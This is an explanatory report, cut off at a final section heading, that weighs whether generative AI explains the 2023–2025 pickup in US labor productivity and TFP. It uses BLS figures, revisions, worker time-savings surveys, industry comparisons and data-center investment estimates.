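# Whether AI Shows Up in US Productivity Statistics, 2023–2025

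## How US productivity is measured and what the 2023–2025 figures show

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. Over decades it largely determines how fast a country's living standards can rise, because people can't keep consuming more per hour of work unless they also produce more. US labor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, which is slow by American standards, and has grown by about 2.2% a year since about mid-2022. This difference compounds over time, since output per hour doubles in about 47 years at the earlier rate and about 32 years at the later one.

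The pickup happened in the same years that generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, came into wide use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The official statistics cannot directly show whether AI caused any of the pickup, because they measure only output and inputs. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on March 5, lists technology, investment, how fully firms use their capacity, the organization of production, managerial skill and workforce effort among the factors that can change output per hour, which reflects their combined effect.

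### Output, prices and hours

BLS calculates productivity from data that other programs collect for other purposes. To measure output, it starts with gross domestic product (GDP), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles, and subtracts the output of general government, nonprofit institutions and households. The headline productivity figures also exclude farms, so they cover the nonfarm business sector, which made up about 76% of GDP in 2025.

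GDP is first measured in dollars, which rise with prices as well as production, so statisticians divide spending by a price index, called the deflator, to estimate real output. If a software company's sales rise 5% while its prices rise 2%, its real output has risen about 3%. If part of that 2% was payment for a better product, the true price increase was smaller and real output grew by more than 3%. The price adjustment can be large relative to the productivity growth being measured. In the August 6 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), nonfarm output grew at an annual rate of 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026 while its deflator rose 7.0%. Dollar output was therefore growing at nearly 9%, mostly because of higher prices. An error of half a point in the deflator would have changed productivity growth, then 1.4%, by half a point.

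BLS gets its data on hours mainly from a monthly employer survey of jobs and paid hours. It subtracts paid time off, adds an estimate of off-the-clock work, and uses a household survey to cover the self-employed and unpaid family workers. If an office worker uses a chatbot to finish a report in half the time but does no other work in the time saved, neither output nor hours change. Productivity rises only when the saved time leads to more output or fewer recorded hours.

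### Total factor productivity

Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for this by dividing output by a weighted combination of labor and capital, with each input weighted by its share of total costs. BLS groups hours by workers' age, education and sex and weights them by pay, so an hour from a highly paid group counts for more. It weights each type of capital by the estimated cost of renting it for a year. A computer that loses its value in a few years therefore counts for more, per dollar, than a warehouse that lasts for decades.

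The link between the two measures is called the growth-accounting identity. Write *Y* for output, *H* for hours, *K* for capital, *Q* for the composition of the workforce (its mix of ages and education, roughly its skill), *A* for TFP and *s* for capital's share of costs. With *g* standing for a growth rate:

*g(Y) ≈ g(A) + s × g(K) + (1 − s) × [g(H) + g(Q)]*

Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives labor productivity:

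*g(Y/H) ≈ g(A) + s × g(K/H) + (1 − s) × g(Q)*

Labor productivity growth is approximately the sum of total factor productivity (TFP) growth, capital deepening (capital's cost share times the growth of capital per hour worked), and a contribution from a more skilled workforce.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published on March 19, divides labor productivity growth into contributions from capital deepening (growth in capital per hour), workforce composition and total factor productivity (TFP). In 2024, labor productivity grew 3.0%. Capital per hour grew 2.7% and contributed 1.1 percentage points, which implies a capital share of about 0.4. Workforce composition contributed 0.3 points and TFP 1.5. In 2025, labor productivity grew 2.2%, with 0.9 points from capital deepening, 0.4 from composition and 0.8 from TFP. In both years, the contributions sum to 0.1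 points less than the published growth because of rounding. Labor productivity growth slowed by 0.8 points between the two years, and weaker TFP growth accounts for 0.7 points of the slowdown.

BLS calculates total factor productivity (TFP) growth as the part of output growth not explained by growth in labor, capital, and other inputs. This residual includes technical progress, but also economies of scale, shifts of work from weaker to stronger firms, and errors in measuring output and inputs. The San Francisco Fed publishes utilization-adjusted TFP, which tries to remove the effect of changes in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

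AI could enter the identity in two places. If a company buys servers and its output rises in step, the gain appears as capital deepening. If its staff get more done with the same equipment, TFP rises. AI could also lower TFP for a while if firms install expensive equipment before they have much use for it, because capital would rise and output would not. In 2024, the latest year with a detailed breakdown, computing hardware accounted for a modest part of the growth in capital input. BLS attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.7% growth to information-processing equipment, a category that also includes communications gear and medical instruments. Software, research and other intellectual property contributed 1.6 points.

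### The figures for 2023–2025

Annual TFP growth for 2023 comes from the BLS series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). The other figures are from the three BLS releases of March and August.

| Period | Labor productivity growth (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) | Date of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.6 | March 2026 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 1.0 | March 2026 |
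| 2023 | 2.0 | 1.6 | March 2026 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | August 2026 for labor productivity, March for TFP |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 0.8 | August 2026 for labor productivity, March for TFP |

Labor productivity grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. Most of the acceleration, 0.4 points, came from total factor productivity (TFP), which is the remainder after capital and labor composition are counted and the hardest component to interpret. Growth in capital per hour rose from 1.8% to 2.2% a year, which added a little under 0.2 points at a capital share of 0.4. Labor composition grew at the same pace in both periods.

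Average productivity growth depends heavily on the starting year. Labor productivity fell 1.5% in 2022, so an average that begins in 2023 measures growth from a low base. Growth averaged about 2.4% a year in 2023–25, but including 2022 lowers the average to 1.4%, no better than in the 2010s. The 2019–25 average avoids that low base, but given the later years, it implies growth of roughly 5% in 2020, when many less skilled workers lost their jobs in the pandemic and ChatGPT did not yet exist. The 2023–25 and 2019–25 averages are both valid, but neither cleanly isolates the years of generative AI.

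The timing is also hard to reconcile with a simple story of AI raising productivity, because TFP growth slowed as the tools spread, from 1.6% in 2023 to 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. One weak year proves little in such a volatile series (FRED has 3.9% for 2021 and −1.1% for 2022), but gains were also less widespread across industries in 2025. On November 20, 2026, BLS reported that TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to the Targeted News Service, which relays government reports. The count for 2024 was 13 of 21, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases*. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ in length, but a change in the list could hardly explain all of the drop.

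### How far revisions move the picture

All of these numbers are provisional to some degree. In its March 5 release BLS took in the yearly correction of the payroll survey, which lowered hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Output stayed as it was. The same output from fewer hours means higher productivity, and growth for 2024 went from 2.8% to 3.0% without anyone having found an extra dollar of production. The third quarter of 2025 is the plainest case. Output growth stood at 5.4% before and after, hours growth went from 0.5% to 0.2%, and so productivity growth went from 4.9% to 5.2%. (BLS states quarterly changes at annual rates, that is, as the growth a full year at that pace would bring.)

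The next revision was downward. On March 5 BLS put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. On March 24 it cut the figure to 1.8%, when economists had expected 2.4%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4*. This time the change came from output growth, which BLS lowered from 2.6% to 1.5%, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported from the new release. By August BLS had lowered the quarter's productivity growth to 1.6%. Annual figures are much more reliable than quarterly ones. Productivity growth for 2025 as a whole fell only from 2.2% to 2.1%, because a percentage point at an annual rate is only about a quarter of a point on the level of output, and the fourth quarter is only a quarter of the year.

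BLS published its TFP estimate for 2025 on March 19, five days before the cut to output, and based it on the March 5 output figures. With the lower output, TFP growth in 2025 would be nearer 0.7% than 0.8%.

The estimate of capital input for 2025 is also provisional. For earlier years BLS distinguishes 90 types of asset, but for 2025 it has only 6, one of which, equipment, combines servers with trucks and machine tools. If firms shifted their spending toward computers in 2025, the 6-type method would tend to miss some of the growth in capital input, because computers carry a high rental weight. The detailed estimate would then show more capital deepening and lower TFP growth. This is a reasonable guess, but the revisions for 2024 went the other way. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), which covers private business including farms, newer source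 data lowered the growth of capital input in 2024 from 2.9% to 2.6% and raised TFP growth from 1.3% to 1.5%. TFP growth was revised up again in March 2026, to 1.6%.

The early figures for 2026 are even less settled. In *Q1 2026*, Fleming (2026) saw a revival of productivity growth in the first quarter, when productivity was up 2.9% from a year earlier but grew at an annual rate of only 0.8% from the previous quarter. In June BLS cut the 0.8% to 0.3%, after BEA had lowered its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 2.0% to 1.6%, which Quartz (2026) attributed to weaker investment and consumer spending. In August the productivity figure returned to 0.8%. For the third quarter, BLS reported productivity growth of 3.6% on November 5. That figure may well go up, because on November 25 BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3%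 pace in third quarter*).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* also gives a steadier number, the change over four quarters, which was 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The August figures for the first three of those quarters, combined with 3.6% for the last, would give only about 1.9%, so BLS must have raised at least one of the earlier figures since August.

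Once a year, usually in September, BEA also revises several years of the national accounts, and BLS recalculates productivity to match. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) did so in its January 8 release, which incorporated BEA's update of September 25, 2025. The March and August estimates for 2023–2025 predate the autumn 2026 update, which may have changed them by a few tenths of a percentage point.

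Labor productivity growth in 2023–25 was nearly a percentage point above its 2007–19 average, so revisions of a few tenths would not erase the pickup. The revisions to annual growth described above were 0.1 or 0.2 points each, which matters far more for estimating AI's contribution. If AI added one or two tenths of a point a year, its whole contribution would be about the size of a routine correction to the payroll survey, and no one could identify it just by looking at the national totals.

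Economists have therefore looked for other evidence, and they disagree about what it shows. Some think AI already accounts for part of the measured pickup. Others attribute the pickup to different causes, including more intensive use of workers and equipment and an undercount of hours worked. Still others think AI's gains come late or go unrecorded, partly because the accounts leave out much of what firms spend on training and on reorganizing work around a new technology.

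## The case that AI is already visible in the figures

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that AI had begun to raise measured US productivity. BLS had just cut its estimate of 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while fourth-quarter GDP growth was tracking at 3.7%. When output grows and employment barely does, output per worker rises. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its 1.4% average over the past decade, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He thought firms had spent several years investing in AI and were now entering a "harvest phase".

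BLS now puts productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%. That is about 0.7 points above the decade's average, roughly half the excess Brynjolfsson had estimated. The fourth quarter probably explains some of the difference. The first official estimate of GDP growth in that quarter was 1.4%, not 3.7%, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

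The jobs revision is also small relative to total employment. The Economist equated a gain of 181,000 jobs, or about 15,000 a month, with employment growth of 0.1% a year. On that scale, the 403,000 jobs that BLS removed are about a quarter of 1% of employment, so the revision could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Wide gaps between output growth and employment growth are also fairly common, with output outgrowing employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

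Dividing output by jobs can show that productivity rose, but not why. As evidence of AI's role, Brynjolfsson pointed to a small group of "power users" who automate whole workflows with AI agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. He acknowledged that many businesses still used AI in minimal ways, and that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. Attributing the rise to AI therefore requires an independent estimate of how much AI adds to output.

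### Adding up the hours workers save

Every quarter, Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard survey a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask those with jobs whether they used generative AI for work in the past week. The share who did rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* In more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% do at least half of them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

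The survey then asks users to estimate how many more hours they would have needed to finish the same week's work without AI. In November 2024 the answers averaged 5.4% of users' working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Including non-users, who by definition save no time, lowered the average to 1.4% of all hours worked.

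The last step converts hours into output. Bick, Blandin and Deming put the hours, wages and time savings into a standard production model, in which output depends on capital as well as labor. In such a model, freeing 1.4% of hours raises output by less than 1.4%, because workers have no more equipment than before. They estimated a potential gain of 1.1% by the second half of 2024, relative to 2022.

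Official productivity growth over 2023 and 2024 is now about 5%, so a gain of 1.1% would be a little over a fifth of the total. When the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) made the same comparison, the official figures for the two years were 1.6% and 2.3%, and the same gain would have been more than a quarter of the total. AI's apparent share fell only because the official figures rose.

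Reported savings have grown since then. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the US and six European countries in 2025 and early 2026. In the US, 37.1% of workers had used AI in the previous week, and these users saved an average of 6.1% of their hours. Multiplying the two gives savings of 2.3% of all hours. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it counts "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly US series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, shows similar savings, rising from 1.4% of all hours in late 2024 to 2.0% in late 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

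Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) calculated in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that by mid-2025 productivity had grown 1.9 percentage points more since ChatGPT's release than it would have on its 2015–19 trend. Generative AI was then saving workers 1.8% of their hours. If each hour saved adds as much output as in the 2024 calculation, the savings would raise output by about 1.4%, which could explain roughly three quarters of the excess growth.

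This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that workers use the time they save to do more work, and some may instead work less without telling their employer. Bick expects this to be temporary, since firms will eventually notice and expect more from people who have the tools. The Economist made a similar calculation for the year to early 2026 and estimated a boost to productivity growth of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points, which it called "almost certainly too generous". It mentioned slacking, as well as studies in which people using AI worked longer or produced low-quality text that someone else had to fix.

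Workers' survey answers also leave out some of the gains from AI. If a firm automates a task completely and lays off the people who did it, no worker remains to report the saving. Some workers use AI to do a better job in the same time, which the question about hours misses. Others use AI built into a search engine or another program without realizing it.

Experiments offer a partial check on whether people can estimate their own time savings. Bick and colleagues collected eight studies of workers including software developers, customer support agents, consultants and taxi drivers. AI raised productivity by 5% to 96% in these studies, with an average of 31%. In the US tracker, workers spent 6.3% of their hours using AI in the second quarter of 2026 and reported saving 2.2%, so each hour with AI saved about a third of an hour, close to the experimental average. In the seven-country survey,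 however, each hour with AI saved 0.6 hours, nearly twice that average. Self-reports seem to have the right order of magnitude but not much more precision. The experiments may overstate the gains, because researchers tend to study jobs where AI looks promising and may not publish null results.

Even if the self-reports were perfect, the calculation would still be only an estimate of how AI should have affected output, because it uses no data on output growth. The survey would have produced the same 1.1% if BLS had recorded no productivity growth since 2022. To find AI's effect in the official statistics, economists have to look for a pattern it would leave there, most obviously a difference between industries that use AI heavily and those that hardly use it.

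### Comparing industries

Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed ran two versions of this comparison. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, combined industry productivity data from the Chicago Fed with a Census Bureau survey of the share of firms using AI. They first plotted each industry's productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 against its AI adoption rate. The line that best fits the points is:

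*productivity growth (% a year) = 0.80 + 0.199 × share of firms using AI (%)*

An industry where 20% of firms use AI would grow about two percentage points a year faster than one where 10% do. The relationship is statistically significant, and differences in adoption account for 19% of the variation in growth between industries (R-squared).

Their second test was whether high-adoption industries drove the national pickup. They measured how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since 2010–19. That contribution depends on the industry's size as well as its growth rate. Ten points more adoption went with an increase in contribution of only 0.04 points, and the R-squared was 0.03. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers use AI.

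I̶t̶ matters that the first test uses growth rates as they stand and the second uses changes.

Productivity in information and professional services was already growing fast before generative AI existed, so the upward slope in the first test would appear even if AI had no effect. Causation could also run the other way, as Çakır Melek and Miller note, since firms in thriving industries have more money to spend on new tools.

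*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), sorts industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The high group contains information, finance, and professional and business services, and the low group includes construction, utilities, and leisure and hospitality. Productivity seems to grow faster in the high group, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, with no clear break when generative AI arrived. A widening gap between the high and low groups could be early evidence of an AI effect, but the note finds no clear sign of one so far.

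In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson also compared changes. He measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25, then compared that change with the share of firms using AI, giving large employers more weight. Sectors with higher adoption saw larger increases, but the link was weak enough that chance could explain it.

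Retail is largely responsible for the correlation's weakness, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly calls this "thin statistical ice", because with so few sectors, removing the one that fits worst will nearly always improve the fit. Excluding retail also leaves out a large part of the pickup that needs explaining, since retail was among the four biggest contributors to productivity growth after 2022 in the Kansas City Fed's data.

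The most favorable US result comes from Bick and colleagues, who measured adoption by the share of workers using AI rather than the share of firms. To account for industries that were already growing fast, they subtracted each industry's 2015–19 growth trend from its growth between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Worker adoption 10 percentage points higher was associated with 1.1 points of extra growth a year, or 2.9 points over the whole period. The correlation of 0.46 is borderline, because with 18 industries a simple correlation needs to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

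The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) has richer data for Europe than for the US, with about 250 combinations of country and industry from 29 countries. This allows it to control for whatever was common to a country or to an industry across Europe. A placebo test on 2015–19, when generative AI could not have had an effect, found essentially no link between later AI adoption and productivity growth. For 2022–24 the link was significant, and a ten-point increase in the share of firms using AI was associated with 1.1 to 2.6 points of extra growth a year. The paper says of its estimates, "They are not causal," and they are only indirect evidence about the US, but they make the US pattern harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

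The size of the US estimate is a reason to take that warning seriously. About 43% of US workers use AI at work. If every ten points of adoption had added 2.9 points of growth, AI would have raised US productivity by about 12% since late 2022, but total growth over 2023–25 was only about 7%. The estimate is also about five times what workers' reports imply. If ten more workers in every hundred used AI and each saved 6.1% of their hours, they would save 0.6% of all hours. AI could be raising output in ways that workers don't notice, but it seems more likely that much of the slope reflects other things that high-adoption industries have in common.

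Tests that compare industries' growth rates show a moderate link with AI, while tests that weight industries by size, as the national figure does, show a weak link or almost none. It may well be that AI helped some industries speed up but those industries didn't account for most of the national pickup.

### The information sector

If AI is raising productivity anywhere, it should be in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there grew 13.7% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Output per worker in the whole economy grew 2.2% over the same period, compared with an average of 1.2% a year.

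The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so its share of real value added is roughly 7%. The most that its unusual growth could have added to the national figure is therefore:

*(13.7 − 7.7) × 0.07 ≈ 0.4 percentage points*

That is large compared with a pickup of about 0.7 points a year, but it is an upper bound because it counts all growth above the average as AI's effect. Growth in a single year can exceed a sixteen-year average for many reasons, and half of the year measured here falls after 2025. The 7% share is probably somewhat high as well, since inflation-adjusted figures tend to overstate the weight of sectors whose prices have fallen relative to others.

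Falling employment accounts for part of the rise in output per worker. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, as Ma reported. Brown thought earlier job cuts had probably reversed pandemic overhiring. But firms kept cutting jobs as business boomed, so Brown concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". That is plausible, though companies can also keep cutting staff for some time after a hiring spree for reasons unrelated to AI.

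The sector also sells AI. When a data center rents out more computing power, the sector's output rises with few extra employees, even if nobody works faster. Consistent with this, Çakır Melek and Miller found that the source of the sector's contribution to productivity growth had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications toward data processing, hosting and publishing. Such growth would be a real effect of AI on the statistics, but different from the time savings that workers report.

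Those savings are too small to explain the jump. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, workers in the information sector reported saving 2.9% of their hours in the second quarter of 2025 and 4.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Even if workers used all of the additional time to produce more, that 1.2-point increase would account for only about a fifth of the six points of unusual growth.

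## The case that other causes explain the pickup

US productivity growth picked up around the middle of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and very few firms were using AI even a year later. In October 2025 about 10% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. According to Fleming, the share had risen 4.0 percentage points over the previous year and 2.3 points the year before, so it was under 4% in October 2023. Data-center spending surged above its earlier trend only in mid-2024, two years into the pickup, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026).

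Syverson, in the Economic Innovation Group essay, concludes only that AI was probably not the sole initial cause of the pickup. Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI's effect on national productivity growth has been small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI, though they expect AI's effects to be large and persistent eventually. San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly similarly found, in the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?*, that most studies of the whole economy had turned up little sign of a significant AI effect. A few months later she added that companies "say they haven't seen the productivity yet", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*.

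The timing argument is weakest in its choice of start date. Measured productivity jumped early in the pandemic, then fell until roughly mid-2022. Syverson thinks this swing was mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively firms used them. But if productivity had dropped below its trend by mid-2022, some of the growth since then is recovery and needs no new cause. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, doubts that there has been much acceleration. Output per hour grew about 2% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, only slightly faster than its 2004–19 trend. Klein's baseline includes the last part of the internet boom, so it is higher than one based on the 2010s alone.

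Even so, the timing argument would still hold if the pickup had started a year later than Syverson thinks, because no more than a few percent of firms were using AI by then. Some workers were probably using chatbots before their employers reported it, but that narrows the gap between the pickup and AI use without closing it.

### What else changed after the pandemic

Syverson points to two developments that coincided with the start of the pickup. Workers changed jobs unusually often as the economy came out of the pandemic, and people started unusually many businesses. Both can raise productivity without any new technology. When workers leave a badly run firm for a better one, they produce more per hour, and new firms can bring in better methods or take customers from weaker rivals.

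These causes explain 2022 better than 2024. A wave of job switching raises the level of productivity, but growth returns to its old rate once the wave has passed. Switching in 2021 and 2022 therefore seems unlikely to have produced 3.0% growth in 2024 by itself. New businesses explain the later years somewhat better, because they need time to grow. Syverson doesn't estimate how much either contributed.

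St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) argues in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* that firms facing rapidly rising labor and other costs have invested heavily in automation for several years, and that this investment is probably a major source of the faster productivity growth. The timing fits, since costs surged before and during the early pickup. But this explanation overlaps with AI, because Musalem counts AI among the automation technologies.

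Capital per hour accelerated only slightly in the BLS figures, adding less than 0.2 points to productivity growth. It should have accelerated much more if spending on machines were the main cause. Automation could still have contributed more if the machines produced more than they cost to use, because the excess would appear in TFP. Recent investment data also give Musalem's case little support. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. That total includes much besides automation, but it doesn't look like ordinary firms broadly increased their spending on equipment.

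A change in who works is unlikely to explain the pickup. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does Immigration Shape Average Labor Productivity?* tracks an index of worker quality that reflects shifts between native-born workers and immigrants from different regions. The index stayed within 1% of its level in the first quarter of 2023, while BLS productivity rose 8.2%. The index dipped by about 0.6% in the second half of 2023 and again in 2024, and had recovered by early 2025. A one-percentage-point rise in the employment share of Latin American-born workers, whose average productivity is lower, barely changed the index.

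AI may also have added to a rise that it did not start. Syverson thinks AI could well be contributing now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts. The reasoning is sound, because the effects of a post-pandemic reshuffle should wear off while AI use keeps spreading. If one cause faded as the other grew, total growth might look much the same throughout. Economists can't detect this shift from the national figures, especially since they are so noisy. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) reports that year-over-year productivity growth has ranged from −2% to 7%. The timing argument is therefore strong for 2022 and 2023 but much weaker for 2025.

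### Better tools or greater efficiency

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster compared labor productivity with the bank's utilization-adjusted TFP. If a restaurant goes from half full to full with the same cooks and ovens, output per hour and ordinary TFP both rise. Adjusted TFP should stay the same because the restaurant has no better way of cooking.

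Labor productivity and total factor productivity moved together for most of the period right after the pandemic, but labor productivity has since grown faster. Abdelrahman and Foerster think capital deepening explains the gap. In their view, investment in AI and other technology has given workers better tools, such as software and computing capacity, but the economy has not yet become much more efficient at using labor and capital together.

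They also estimated the probability that the US has entered a lasting era of high growth. Their regime-switching model assumes that the economy is always in either a fast or a slow state, and that each state tends to last for years. Growth in any quarter equals the average for the current state plus random noise. No one can observe the state directly, but some runs of growth figures are more likely in one state than in the other. In its simplest form the calculation is Bayes' rule:

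*P(fast | data) = p × L(fast) / [p × L(fast) + (1 − p) × L(slow)]*

*p* is the probability of the fast state before the latest figures arrive, and *L* is how likely those figures would be in each state. Because states last a long time, *p* stays close to the previous quarter's result, and one good quarter changes it only slightly.

For the fourth quarter of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability of a fast state using labor productivity and 21% using adjusted TFP. St. Louis Fed staff, using another regime-switching approach, estimated 25% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Musalem. The labor productivity result is unsurprisingly close to 50%, because the recent growth rate of 2.2% is almost exactly halfway between the averages Williams gives for past fast periods (around 3%) and slow ones (around 1.5%).

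Abdelrahman and Foerster are more hopeful than these numbers suggest, because the 1990s boom looked similar at first. Labor productivity began to pull ahead of adjusted TFP around mid-1996. When they ran the model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising and the one based on labor productivity was higher, but neither was conclusive. Economists at the time had even weaker evidence, because the test uses figures that statisticians later revised. Williams likewise finds that professional forecasters did not fully recognize the boom until several years after it began.

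The comparison shows that an inconclusive result is compatible with an early boom. It can't show that a boom is likely, because it covers only a case where one followed. A better test would count how often growth faded after the model produced similar probabilities. Even a probability of 100% would mean only that growth was fast and likely to last, not that AI caused it.

The BLS figures also fit the capital-deepening explanation poorly. Capital deepening contributed slightly less to labor productivity growth in 2025 than in 2024, even as AI investment surged, though the 2025 estimate is provisional. A longer comparison, using averages of the annual BLS figures, also counts against this explanation.

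| BLS figures, average growth (% a year) | 2007–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The gap between labor productivity growth and TFP growth mostly reflects capital deepening. It has widened by only about 0.2 percentage points, and TFP accounts for the rest of the acceleration. Syverson agrees, writing in a note that the recent pattern in labor productivity also holds for TFP.

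Utilization, meaning how fully firms use their staff and equipment, probably explains much of the disagreement between the two TFP series. The San Francisco Fed adjusts for it and BLS does not. The BLS series fell in 2022 and rose in 2023. If firms used their existing resources more fully in 2023, that would account for some of the rise, and the San Francisco Fed's adjustment would remove that part. Fuller use would then be a rival explanation for part of the pickup, at least in 2023.

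The San Francisco Fed series also covers the whole business sector, while the BLS series leaves out farms. Its output measure is close to the BLS one but conceptually distinct, as Klein points out. Economists can't observe utilization and have to estimate it, which adds a source of error to the adjusted series. Its 21% is therefore not definitive, and it doesn't show that the 57% is spurious.

### Building AI and using it

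AI can raise measured output even if nobody works any faster. Building a data center counts as investment, and so as part of GDP, whether or not customers ever use it. If suppliers need few workers to build and equip it, output per hour can rise too. That rise would come from spending on AI rather than from the efficiency gains people usually mean by an AI productivity boom.

Imports greatly reduce the effect of data-center spending on GDP. GDP covers only domestic production, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis counts an imported server as investment and then subtracts the same amount as an import. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing and other IT equipment. Furman assumes that close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction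 are imported, for an overall import share of 75%. Carollo and colleagues estimate that only about half of data-center spending goes to imports, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board have a method for netting out imports with public data. They add up the contributions to GDP growth from software, data-center buildings, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. Leaving out a small correction for compounding, each contribution to annualized growth is:

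*contribution ≈ 4 × share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth in the quarter*

Soto and colleagues then include net exports of computers and parts, which usually subtract from growth. Some imported computers go to households rather than businesses, and the accounts don't separate the two. They therefore multiply the import share by *w*, imports of capital goods divided by imports of capital and consumer goods combined (excluding cars and food). They treat exports the same way.

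If computer investment is 1% of GDP and grows 10% in a quarter, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to annualized growth. If computer imports are also 1% of GDP and grow 10%, and *w* is 0.6, they subtract 0.24 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.16 points.

By this method, the AI-related categories contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but the net amount varied widely because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. The result probably overstates AI's contribution, because software, one of the two largest positive items, includes much that is unrelated to AI, and *w* describes trade in general rather than trade in servers, which hardly any households buy. But the method also leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centers.

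Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model, FRB/US, to estimate how different the economy would be without the data-center buildout. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–22 trend, but imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that. The buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Together with the accompanying stock-market boom, which makes households richer and leads them to spend more, it had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points. These estimates cover effects on demand and leave out any productivity gains from AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

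An extra 0.3% of GDP since mid-2024 would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, even if all of it came from the nonfarm business sector and required no extra hours of work. If imports made up half of the spending, the domestic part and this upper limit would both be about twice as large. The true effect is probably well below the limit, because the buildout also adds hours worked by electricians and construction crews, and extra output produced at average productivity doesn't change the national average. The buildout also can't explain the first two years of the pickup.

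The buildout may even have temporarily lowered TFP, because imported servers count as capital when firms install them, before customers start paying to use them. This delay could partly explain why adjusted TFP looks weak, and it would not mean that the technology has failed.

### Hours that may be missing

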